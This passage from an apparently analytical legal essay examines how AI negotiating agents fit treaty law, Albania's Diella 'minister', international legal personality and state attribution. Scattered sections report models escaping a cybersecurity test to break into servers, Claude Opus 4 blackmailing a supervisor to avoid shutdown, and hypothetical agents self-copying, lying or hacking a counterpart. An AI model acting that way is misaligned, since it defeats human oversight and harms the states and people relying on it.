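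Article 50, on corruption, fits less well, so fraud would be the simpler claim. An AI agent cannot personally profit from a bribe, and B did not corrupt A's "representative" if that representative was a minister who knew nothing about the manipulation. If B bribed the engineer who wrote the AI agent's instructions, the engineer was not the representative either, although the article does cover indirect corruption.

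In all these cases, Article 45 bars a state from invoking the ground if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as if it were. States seldom use these rules. Klabbers cites Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, who recalled only one occasion in more than thirty-five years of practice when a state suggested that an existing treaty might be invalid. A would probably ask B to renegotiate, using the legal arguments mainly to improve its own bargaining position.

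### Promises a state makes alone

An AI agent could also commit a state without any counterpart accepting an offer. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), which Australia and New Zealand brought against France, the International Court held that public statements by the French president and ministers bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court found that France had intended to be bound, and that no other state had to reply or promise anything in return.

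The International Law Commission's 2006 guiding principles on unilateral declarations by states contain a rule similar to Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: a declaration binds a state only if made by an authority with the power to do so. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, who can sign treaties without full powers, have this authority automatically, and others may have it within their field. The International Court of Justice had taken the same view earlier that year in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. It accepted that Rwanda's justice minister could in principle bind the state on matters within her remit, but found her promise that Rwanda would "shortly" withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties too vague to be binding.

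Suppose that A's AI agent, instead of writing to B, announced on the trade ministry's website that A would cut its tariff to 3% for all countries. The announcement would be public and specific, which favours treating it as a binding promise. But no official would have made it, so anyone relying on it would have to argue that the ministry had adopted it by letting the agent publish in its name. The principles call for a restrictive interpretation in cases of doubt, so A would very likely not be bound if it corrected the announcement promptly. The announcement would be much harder to withdraw if A left it up for months and foreign exporters built factories in reliance on it, because the principles forbid arbitrary revocation and treat reliance as relevant.

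### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a virtual assistant named Diella as a cabinet minister. Diella had previously helped citizens on the state's e-Albania website. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that it would oversee all public procurement contracts, and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

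The decrees that formed the government did not appoint Diella to any post. President Bajram Begaj signed one appointing the prime minister and another appointing the cabinet. Both gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members. Three days after the second decree, Rama had a video played in parliament in which Diella's avatar, dressed in folk costume, told lawmakers that it might not be human but was constitutional. Opposition members walked out.

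Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert quoted by DW, objected that a minister, in the constitutional sense, must be a physical person who is accountable to citizens. Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law.

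The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 without ruling on the merits, which left the decrees in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). The provisions concerned one individual, Rama, and set no general rules that the Court could review. The lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of other institutions. Diella did not hold a constitutional office, so there was no minister whose eligibility the Court could examine.

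The opposition lost partly because the Court agreed with its main point. The Court gave its full reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the Court described Diella as an AI platform that processes data in public procurement and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. It said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official or body that legally holds a power is always responsible for anything done through the tool. Two judges dissented because they thought the Court should have decided the merits. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because the office requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

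Rama has come to use similar language. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that a named person must be accountable for every decision affecting the public. But Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reported that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year after the announcement, and that the state agency that built it was under investigation. In November the government was still presenting the system as its virtual minister. In a video covered by 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar introduced a reform that centralises public purchasing.

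The judgment applies Albanian law and does not decide who may represent Albania abroad. But a foreign government that received a treaty offer in Diella's name could hardly claim to have believed that Diella was a minister, now that Albania's highest constitutional authority has publicly held otherwise. If Rama sent the offer himself, however, the text would bind Albania on his authority, even if an avatar read it out, because a head of government needs no full powers.

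## Whether an AI system can itself be a party to a treaty

No AI system can be a party to a treaty today, because none has the legal personality that international law requires. So if A's AI agent did not represent A when it accepted 3%, B could not successfully argue that the agent made the promise as a party itself. But several kinds of entity besides states do have legal personality, and their history suggests what an AI system would need to gain it.

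### What international legal personality is

The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In 1948 attackers killed several people working for the UN, including Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for such harm. States could bring such claims, but the UN is not a state.

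The Court first asked whether the UN had international personality, meaning rights that it could require its members to respect. The UN Charter did not settle this expressly, so the Court looked at what the founding states had created. The UN had its own organs and tasks, and its members had promised to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Court concluded that the UN could not achieve its purposes without personality and was therefore an international person, though not a state.

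According to the Court, the subjects of a legal system need not all have the same nature or the same rights, and their nature depends on the needs of the community. A state has every right and duty that international law recognises. An organisation has only those that follow from the purposes and functions stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. The UN could bring claims because it could not work if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. It could also claim for harm to its staff, although the Charter did not mention such claims, because people on dangerous missions had to be able to rely on the UN rather than on their own governments.

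The Court also held that the UN could bring claims against states that had never joined it. According to *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, the Court reasoned that fifty states, then the vast majority, could create an entity whose legal personality did not depend on each state's recognition.

An entity with legal personality does not necessarily have the capacity to make treaties. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states. It preserves the legal force of agreements that states make with other subjects of international law, but it does not determine which of those subjects can make treaties.

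### Entities near the line

| Entity | Rights or duties under international law | Can it make treaties? |
|---|---|---|
| State | All that international law recognises | Yes |
| International organisation | Those its functions require | Yes, within its functions |
| Holy See | Broad rights, including sovereignty over Vatican City | Yes |
| Armed group | Duties under the law of armed conflict | Not unless recognised as a belligerent |
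| Company | Some rights, such as claims under investment treaties | No |

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, lost its territory when Italy took Rome in 1870, but states continued to treat it as an international person. Italy recognised the Holy See's sovereignty over Vatican City in a 1929 treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi note in *Treaty-Following AI* that states widely accept the Holy See's capacity to make treaties even though it does not meet all the strict criteria for a state.

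For armed groups, the most useful ruling is a 2004 decision of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and the Sierra Leonean government had set up to try those most responsible for crimes in the country's civil war. In July 1999 the government had signed a peace agreement in Lomé, Togo, with a rebel movement, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF). Two defendants argued that the amnesty promised in the agreement barred their trial. Defence lawyers said the agreement was a treaty because foreign states and international organisations had signed it and Sierra Leone's parliament had ratified it.

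The judges did not accept that the Lomé agreement was a treaty. The outside signatories were "moral guarantors" who had taken on no legal obligation, and a state's own classification does not determine whether an agreement is a treaty under international law. The RUF was a faction within Sierra Leone, and nothing showed that any other state had recognised the RUF as an entity with which it could have legal relations. The law of armed conflict bound the RUF but did not give it the capacity to make treaties. The agreement could still create rights and duties under Sierra Leone's own law.

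This reasoning is open to dispute. Kooijmans, a Dutch international lawyer whom the Special Court for Sierra Leone cited, discussed a similar 1994 peace deal in Angola. He argued that when a UN representative co-signs, the rebels commit themselves to the UN as well as to the government. The court replied that a mediator does not become a party by helping others to agree.

Companies have a weaker claim than armed groups to be parties to treaties. In 1933 Iran granted a British oil company a concession, after the League of Nations helped settle a dispute between Iran and Britain. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain took the matter to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil* case (1952), the Court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. Iran had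 accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so the Court could not hear the claim.

Since then, many investment treaties have given companies the right to bring claims against states, but the companies are not parties to those treaties. Some chartered trading companies once had a degree of international personality, so the class of international persons can shrink as well as grow.

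### Testing an AI system

States were willing to deal with the UN and the Holy See as treaty partners, and this is the main difference between them and the RUF or the company in the Iranian case. Power and organisation do not explain who can make treaties, since the RUF fought a government for eight years and the company dominated a country's main industry. But all four consist of people who make the decisions and whom others can hold to a bargain, such as officials, clergy, commanders or directors.

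States have not recognized any AI system as an international legal person. State A could pass a law declaring its AI agent a person, but that would apply only in A's domestic law and would not oblige State B to treat the agent as a treaty partner. A and B could agree to do so between themselves, but two states, unlike the UN's fifty founders, could not create an international person that all other states had to accept.

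Governments also seem to be moving towards control of AI systems. In *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026), the Chinese engineer Gong Ke reports that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI to be "secure and controllable". A government that wants to control AI systems has little reason to recognise them as independent treaty partners.

It is harder to say which people others could hold to an AI system's bargain. If officials must carry out what state A's AI agent promises, state B has in substance a bargain with A, and making the agent a party adds nothing. If nobody has to carry it out, B has a promise of a 3% tariff from something that sets no tariffs and has no treasury. B also could not be sure who its partner was after A had copied, retrained or replaced the model.

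The UN also has people behind it, and the Court still thought its separate personality useful. An AI system would therefore need a function that required personality of its own. The best candidate might be a system that several states jointly trust to monitor an arms agreement, since no single state could run it without arousing suspicion. But those states could set up an international organisation to run the system, and the organisation would then be the party to the treaty rather than the AI system.

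### The argument that AI agents are already actors

The case for changing the law can be put as four premises:

1. International law can recognise new kinds of person when the international community needs them.
2. AI agents now act on their own, rather than merely carrying out their users' decisions.
3. International law should directly bind any entity whose independent conduct seriously affects states.
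4. To bind such an entity, states have to make agreements with it.

If all four are true, states should let AI agents become parties to treaties.

The *Reparation* opinion and Ivanova's (2019) master's thesis, *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence under International Law*, both support the claim that international law can recognise new persons. The thesis sorts theories of personhood into three groups. Some theorists reserve legal personality for rational people who can answer for what they do, and others extend it to all living human beings. For the rest, "person" is a purely formal term, like "one" in arithmetic, and can apply to anything that takes part in legal relations. Ivanova finds this last view the most unbiased and says it could easily include AI systems. The view shows that states could recognise an AI system as a legal person, but it gives them no reason to do so.

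Zhao (2026), a former trade negotiator for China who now works at the International Trade Centre in Geneva, argues in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* that AI agents act on their own. The column, published before a US-China summit in September, describes experimental models that escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into other companies' servers to get a better score. Zhao calls this "the behavior of an actor, not an instrument."

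The incident is good evidence that developers do not fully control their models. It is weaker evidence that the models have purposes of their own, because they were trying to score well on a test that people had set. But an employee who cheats to meet a sales target is also pursuing someone else's goal, and we would not call the employee an instrument. So it seems reasonable to call these models actors in the ordinary sense.

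Breaking into servers does not give an AI agent the capacity to make treaties. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) did much more to establish itself as an actor. It waged a war, abducted more than 500 UN peacekeepers and negotiated a peace agreement that a government signed, but the Special Court for Sierra Leone found that it had no capacity to make treaties.

States probably do not need an entity's agreement to bind it. International law binds rebels and war criminals to rules they never accepted. States could also regulate AI agents through the people who build and deploy them, or write the rules into the software. A treaty-following agent, for example, would be designed to obey its state except where that would breach a designated treaty.

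An agreement with an AI system would add something only if the system could refuse to comply and had something to offer in return. Some researchers propose bargains with AI systems whose goals conflict with those of their developers, but such bargains need not be treaties.

Zhao does not argue for AI systems as treaty parties. *Trump y Xi deben unificar posturas frente a la IA*, the Spanish version of Zhao's column, puts Trump and Xi on the same side of the table, facing the technology that both countries are developing. Zhao wants a neutral body to monitor AI capabilities and publish its findings without recommending policies, as the UN's climate panel does. Meanwhile, governments would draft rules for coexistence between humans and AI, to be used if the monitors confirmed warning signs agreed in advance.

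Zhao argues for starting now because AI may become so embedded in finance, defence and health care that switching it off would be ruinous. This is a reason for states to make treaties with each other about AI. Zhao also asks what it would mean for an AI system to accept rules, but leaves the question open.

An article from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, describes interacting AI agents as an emerging artificial society alongside human civilisation, and so treats the problem as one of coexistence between two communities. If this is right, the candidate for legal personality would be a whole population of agents rather than a single system such as A's negotiator. But a population needs someone to speak for it, as the UN's organs could by making decisions in its name, and no institution can commit the world's AI agents to anything.

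### Why Maas and Olasunkanmi oppose it

Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that nothing categorically rules out international personality for AI agents. States could create it by treaty or through widespread practice that they regard as law, and international courts could develop it. But they think this unlikely because AI agents differ from every earlier case. International organisations received authority delegated by states, while the Holy See and recognised belligerents resembled states in important ways, and in every case human beings ultimately acted. If international law has denied personality even to companies, extending it to software will be harder.

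Maas and Olasunkanmi wrongly write that the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow companies to apply to its court, and add that AI systems would probably fare no better. Companies do bring cases there, and in 2014 the court ordered Russia to pay about 1.9 billion euros to the shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which had itself brought the case. States are therefore somewhat readier to give rights to artificial persons than Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest. But Yukos did not become a party to the Convention by bringing a case, so the error does little to weaken their view of treaty-making.

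Their more important objection is that legal personality would be counterproductive. A treaty is useful because it commits the state, and an AI agent with its own personality would be partly separate from the state that deployed it. This would make it less clear who is responsible when the agent breaks the treaty. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the agents should be contracting parties, and governments would have less incentive to maintain the treaty. Personality is also unnecessary, since treaty-following agents could work without it.

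In the tariff case, if the AI agent were a party in its own right, A could disclaim responsibility by telling B that only the agent had promised the 3%.

The International Tin Council, an international organisation that a group of states had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and left large debts. English courts held that its member states were not liable for them. The creditors were at least dealing with an organisation that governments had funded and controlled, whereas an AI agent might have no funds at all.

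This objection assumes that a state deployed the agent. It is much weaker for an AI system that no state controls, because there is no line of responsibility to blur. Such a system would still need recognition from states, which would probably try to regain control of it first.

### Taking part without being a party

An AI system could still take part in a summit, because attending a negotiation is different from being bound by its result. A state usually names its delegates in credentials, a document from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister that sets out who may speak and vote for it. At the UN General Assembly, a committee of nine states examines these credentials. Credentials allow a delegate to take part in adopting a text, but signing the resulting treaty ordinarily requires full powers. A single document can grant both.

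A state that listed an AI system as its delegate would face the same objections as a state that named one in its full powers. Using the system as an adviser would be much simpler. Delegations bring experts to help them, and an official can consult a language model on a laptop without obtaining credentials for it, unless the conference restricts electronic devices.

Observers can usually speak when the chair allows it and circulate documents, but they cannot vote on decisions. The Holy See and the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation, are both observers at the UN General Assembly. The Holy See is also a party to many treaties, so an entity that is only an observer in one body can still be a party to a treaty.

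In 1994 the UN General Assembly limited new observers to states and intergovernmental organisations, which would exclude an AI system. UN climate conferences can also admit non-profit organisations with relevant expertise, unless a third of the parties present object. An AI company could attend through a business association that has observer status and bring its model, but the association would be the observer.

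Signing a document does not necessarily make someone a party to it. The moral guarantors at Lomé, for example, signed the peace agreement without becoming parties. A summit could likewise list an AI system as a signatory to a declaration as a gesture, without giving the system any rights or duties.

AI systems can also take part informally, before a summit begins. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, published a proposal for a permanent US-China dialogue on AI that he had drafted with an AI model called Astra "after much back and forth". He reasoned that if the two governments are going to talk about AI, "the AI should have a say".

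The American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier would lead the dialogue, which would meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland. Bishop lists 17 American and 15 Chinese participants, none of which is an AI system. All are government or Communist Party bodies, or groups of such bodies. AI laboratories would join expert groups, and private companies would advise governments but not negotiate commitments for them.

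Astra's influence therefore consisted of helping to write a document that a person chose to publish under his own name. That influence could matter if officials took up the proposal, but it does not require legal status. It is also unclear whose views the model contributed, since it was responding to Bishop's requests. Chinese officials would have reason to treat its suggestions as cautiously as Bishop's own.

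## When a state is responsible for what its AI negotiator does

No AI agent can be a party to a treaty today, so a state harmed by an AI agent's conduct has to seek to hold another state responsible. Attribution is the legal step that links the conduct to a particular state by treating it as that state's own act. The rules on attribution are based on the assumption that the actors are people, and lawyers disagree about how well they fit software.

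### What makes an act wrongful

The rules come from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary by the International Law Commission, the UN body that also drafted the Vienna Convention. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in the belief that it is law. Brazil, for example, said in 2021 that states and courts recognise the attribution rules as custom, according to the national positions collected by CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre.

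Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles add no general requirement of intent, negligence or damage, so whether any of these matters depends on the obligation. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, but a promise to charge no more than 3% has no mental element, so a state that charges 5% because of a typing error still breaks it. In the Commission's example, a state that fails to pass a uniform law required by a treaty is in breach even if no other state can show a loss.

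Under Article 3, a state cannot defend itself by pointing to its own law. An internal mandate can hardly carry more weight than a statute, so A could not excuse a breach by showing that its AI agent had ignored the 5% limit.

### Being bound and being in breach

These rules do not determine whether the 3% binds A. The Commission leaves that to the law of treaties.

Accepting an offer breaks no obligation by itself. A may have been careless to let its AI agent accept a tariff that no official wanted, but states have no general duty to negotiate carefully. A breach can occur only later, if the 3% tariff binds A and A's customs service goes on charging 5%. That conduct is easy to attribute to A because customs officers are state officials.

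A state has to answer for harm that its officials do without permission, but an official without permission cannot make treaties for it. Under Article 7 of the 2001 Articles, the conduct of a state's officials counts as the state's own even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. B cannot use this rule to hold A to the 3%, because under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention an unauthorised acceptance has no legal effect unless the state confirms it.

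If A is in breach, it must end the breach and make reparation. Importers in A pay the extra duty, so B's loss would consist of its exporters' lost sales and lower prices. The sum owed would not necessarily be 40 million euros a year, and the loss would be harder to prove than the breach.

A could also breach its obligations to another state without having any valid deal with B. Suppose A's customs software has already started charging 3% on B's goods, while still charging 5% on the same goods from State C. If all three states belong to the World Trade Organization, A normally owes C the best rate it gives anyone, with exceptions for arrangements such as free trade areas. A would breach this duty to C as soon as the software charged the lower rate, even though no official had decided to favour B.

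### The routes from an AI agent to the state

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | How it might cover A's negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces | The trade ministry runs the AI agent |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A statute puts a private firm in charge of tariff talks |
| 7 | Organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey instructions | An official or the firm goes beyond the mandate |
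| 8 | People or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A firm with no statutory powers negotiates at the ministry's request |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A minister adopts what a firm's AI agent did unasked |

The simplest analysis of a ministry that runs its own AI agent comes from Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility* (2021), which studies software that carries out cyber operations by itself. One example is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 competition organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. The competing programs had to protect their own software and attack their rivals' without human intervention. Mayhem's strategic choices often surprised its developers, but they had chosen its goal and supplied its techniques.

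Haataja concludes that such software is a tool that remains linked to human control, though its autonomy changes that link. The legally relevant conduct is that of the officials who bought, programmed and used the tool. If they work for a state organ, the state is responsible, even if the software has unintended effects. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, a later paper by Haataja, also treats these systems as tools.

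Whether Article 7 applies then depends on the official. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because the officers' uniforms and use of the barracks gave them the appearance of official authority. For an AI system, Haataja asks whether the official who used it appeared to act for the state. It does not matter whether the system followed its instructions. An official who ran the ministry's AI agent purely for private profit might fall outside the rule, but messages from the ministry's server would make it hard to show that the official had acted privately.

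Under Article 5, a firm's conduct is attributable to the state if it is part of the firm's public task, but not if it is private business. Haataja takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which experts applied international law to cyber operations. A company with legal power to defend a government's networks by passive means hacks back at an attacker. The hacking is attributable to the state because it was incidental to the defence, but crimes the company commits for its own gain are not. Similarly, if a statute put a firm in charge of A's tariff talks, a lie the firm told to get a better tariff would be A's conduct, but the firm's use of B's confidential figures to speculate on its own account would not.

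Without such a statute, B has to prove a factual link under Article 8. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice required proof that the state had given instructions for each operation in which violations occurred. Article 7 does not apply to these private actors, so if they go beyond their instructions, the state is responsible only for acts incidental to the mission and not clearly outside it.

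Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts as its own afterwards. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it found that the occupation became an act of the state when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to continue it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest in *Treaty-Following AI* that adoption under Article 11 may be the most straightforward way to attribute an AI agent's conduct to a state, but they leave open whether a state can adopt conduct in advance. The wording of Article 11 seems to fit known conduct better than anything an AI agent might do in future. States don't need to rely on a broad reading of it, though, because they can agree on special rules. For example, a treaty could make each party responsible for the conduct of every AI system it deploys.

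### Complete dependence and effective control

The tests for private groups come from the *Nicaragua* case (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court had to decide whether the contras' violations of the law of war counted as acts of the United States.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice used two tests to decide whether the United States was responsible for violations by the contras. Under the first, a group in "complete dependence" on a state is treated as one of its organs, whatever the state's own law says, so everything it does in that capacity counts as the state's conduct. The evidence did not show that the contras were so dependent. Under the narrower test of "effective control", a state is responsible for a particular operation if it controlled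 that operation. American money, training and intelligence did not meet this test, because the contras could have committed the violations without American control. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that these high thresholds often make it hard to attribute the actions of cyber proxies to the state behind them.

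Maas and Olasunkanmi think that a state's AI agents would meet both tests. They argue that an AI agent is completely dependent on the state because it persists only while the state supplies computing power, and because the state steers it by setting its goals. This is convincing if A runs the model on its own machines. But if A rents the model from a foreign company, the agent also depends on the company's data centre, and the company could switch it off against A's wishes.

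The test is also odd to apply to software. The Court used it to ask whether an armed group with its own leaders and aims had any real independence. Almost any machine depends completely on whoever runs it, so we learn little when one passes the test. It would be simpler to say, as Haataja does, that the machine is a tool.

### Whether an act of state needs a human being

The main obstacle to attributing an AI agent's own conduct to a state is a sentence in the Commission's commentary on Article 2, under which an act of the state "must involve some action or omission by a human being ...".

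On a strict reading, this excludes AI agents. The commentary then discusses which persons act on the state's behalf, and quotes a 1923 opinion that states act only through "their agents and representatives". Some scholars conclude that treating an AI agent as an agent of the state would require new law. Staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, take a similar view in Just Security, writing that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. The organisation's policy brief behind that article, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, lists unclear liability among the gaps in existing law.

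Others think the Articles could cover AI systems. Haataja, whom Maas and Olasunkanmi quote, points out that Articles 4 and 5 cover "entities" as well as persons, and that an entity need not have separate legal status. But the Commission was probably thinking of agencies and companies, which consist of people.

The legal scholar Pacholska, writing about autonomous weapons, relies on the word "agent", which appears throughout the Commission's commentary and older arbitral awards. In the *Reparation* opinion of 1949, the International Court defined an agent of the UN very broadly, as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska finds nothing in that definition that rules out a machine. However, the word "person" poses a problem for this argument, as it does in the Vienna Convention.

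Maas and Olasunkanmi rely on the word "some" in the Commission's sentence. They argue that if an act of state needs only some human action, it is enough that people configured, instructed and launched the AI agent. But "some" may mean no more than "an" here. They also cite a 2022 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which affirmed that states are responsible for their wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. The report gives their argument limited support, because an act must be attributable to a state before it can be that state's wrongful act. It does suggest that governments don't want autonomy to become an excuse.

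A later passage in the same commentary supports their conclusion better. The Commission says there that what matters is whether an event is sufficiently connected to conduct attributable to the state. The AI agent's message can be the event, and the officials' decision to deploy it can be the conduct. The state is then responsible even on the strict reading, because human beings acted, and the AI agent does not have to count as a person, an entity or an agent.

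The human involvement required for state responsibility can be quite small. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) raises the concern that AI-assisted targeting leaves people little time for legal review before a strike. This may make the review worthless, but a rushed approval is still a human act, and so is a decision to skip review.

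The approach is weaker for obligations that depend on what officials knew or intended. If the relevant conduct is last week's decision to launch a negotiating system, the officials did not know then what it would do tonight. According to a Partnership on AI paper, state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm. That is right for duties to take care, but not for a fixed promise such as a maximum tariff, which even an unforeseeable malfunction could break.

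Maas and Olasunkanmi compared four solutions: a special liability treaty, international legal personality for AI agents, domestic legal personality, and attributing the agents' actions to states without giving the agents any legal personality. They prefer the last because it changes the law least. They also see a practical reason to write attribution into treaties that AI agents are designed to obey. Otherwise, a capable agent looking for loopholes could reason that a treaty did not cover its actions because it was neither a party nor an arm of one.

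### Control over an act nobody foresaw

If a private firm runs A's negotiator, B may have to prove that A had effective control. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that it seems strange to say a state controls its AI agents when they want treaty-following agents partly because ordinary ones can behave unpredictably.

They answer that states control people and software in different ways. A state can threaten to cut off a militia that disobeys, but it usually cannot stop the militia's members mid-operation. A state can, at least in principle, pause an AI agent at any moment. The *Tallinn Manual* counts the ability to order a halt to ongoing activities as part of effective control.

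But an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. In the tariff case, A's officials were asleep, and sending the acceptance took seconds. The *Nicaragua* judgment also required the state to have actually exercised control over the operation, and an unused switch is only potential control.

A better argument is that the test requires control of the operation, which a state can have without foreseeing each act within it. An officer who orders a raid can control it without predicting every shot. If A's ministry chose the counterpart, the subject, the goal and the starting time, it controlled the negotiation, and the acceptance was an integral part of it.

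Haataja reaches a similar result with a harder example. A state instructs a group to sabotage one uranium plant with software that can learn, and the software also damages a plant in a third country. Haataja thinks this damage would probably still be incidental to the mission, because it results from how the group programmed the software to pursue its goal. The state would escape responsibility only if the group had programmed the software for an unrelated goal.

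So a state can have effective control of a system that chooses unexpected means. The case for effective control is much weaker when the system stops pursuing the state's goal. Just Security mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. If A's negotiator copied itself to an outside server to avoid replacement, the copying would not serve the tariff talks, and A might be unable to stop it. Neither A's goal nor its off switch would then give A effective control.

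A would still find it hard to avoid responsibility if its own ministry had deployed the system, because Article 4 does not require proof of control over each operation. B therefore has good reason to find out before the talks who runs A's AI agent, since A could otherwise weaken B's position by outsourcing its negotiator.

### A false statement and a break-in

Suppose A's AI agent falsely tells B that another country has offered a 2% tariff. If the trade ministry runs the AI agent, the statement is attributable to A for the reasons above, but it is much less clear that A has breached an obligation. International law has no general ban on lying in negotiations, and the International Court held in 1988 that good faith does not create obligations where none would otherwise exist. B's main remedy would be to challenge the treaty's validity for fraud or error. Error might be the safer ground if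 no official knew the statement was false, because it does not require intent to deceive.

Now suppose the AI agent breaks into the network of B's trade ministry and reads its negotiating file. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. B's engineers would have to trace the intrusion to A's system, which may be difficult if it came through servers elsewhere. B's government could then publicly blame A. But only legal attribution makes the intrusion A's act under the law of state responsibility.

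A could not defend itself by saying it had only told the system to get good terms. Reading B's file would serve that aim, and Haataja notes that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent. But states disagree about whether copying data from another government's network, without damaging anything, violates sovereignty. Britain has rejected a separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations.

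The closest precedent involves human spies. Timor-Leste accused Australia of having bugged its cabinet offices in 2004, during talks about oil and gas in the Timor Sea. In December 2013 Australian agents seized documents from a lawyer working for Timor-Leste. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers, including those about future negotiations over the two states' sea boundary. The court found it plausible that a state has a right to negotiate or arbitrate without such interference, but the states settled before it could decide the point. B would therefore have an arguable but uncertain claim.

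### What remains when attribution fails

If no state is responsible for an AI agent's act, a state negotiating with that agent can still respond politically, for example by ending the talks. Its main legal argument would be due diligence, the duty of states to take reasonable steps to prevent activities in their territory from violating other states' rights.

The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court did not establish who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

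If an exporter in A, acting for itself, uses an AI agent that hacks into B's trade ministry, A has not committed the intrusion. But if B tells A about it and A does nothing, A may be responsible for its own failure to act. Some lawyers doubted that this duty to act covers purely digital harm, because the Commission's separate work on harm across borders refers to "physical consequences". *Treaty-Following AI* cites the legal scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states that have taken a position think it covers such harm.

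Due diligence has two drawbacks for B. A is not in breach if it took reasonable care, however serious the harm. And even if A is in breach, B may not recover the whole loss. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court did not attribute the genocide at Srebrenica to Serbia but held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent it. It awarded no financial compensation, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the genocide by acting.

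The duty helps neither side in the original tariff case, because A's own system caused its loss and B lost nothing by being offered a lower tariff.

### A liability treaty like the one for space objects

States could avoid much of the dispute over attribution by agreeing that each state pays for damage its AI agents cause, even if the state did nothing wrong. A 1972 convention makes launching states liable in this way for damage their space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, though they are liable for damage in space only if they were at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

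Pacholska suggests that such a regime could draw on the old maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, or on the strict liability that many countries impose for damage caused by animals. Maas and Olasunkanmi agree that a treaty is possible but expect it to take too long to be a near-term solution.

The comparison with satellites is also limited because it is usually clear which state launched a satellite, and wreckage provides evidence. One company might train an AI agent in one country, another might host it elsewhere, and a ministry in a third might use it. Treaty drafters would have to choose which of these states is responsible. The state that deploys the agent seems the best choice, since it sets the agent's goal and can decide not to use it.

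The space convention also covers only death, injury, and lost or damaged property. A similar treaty for AI agents might help B if a break-in destroyed its files, but it would not cover a bad bargain. Even if it did, it would make A pay only for harm to others, and the 40 million euros in the tariff case is A's own loss.

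## Who is bound and who pays when AI agents make contracts

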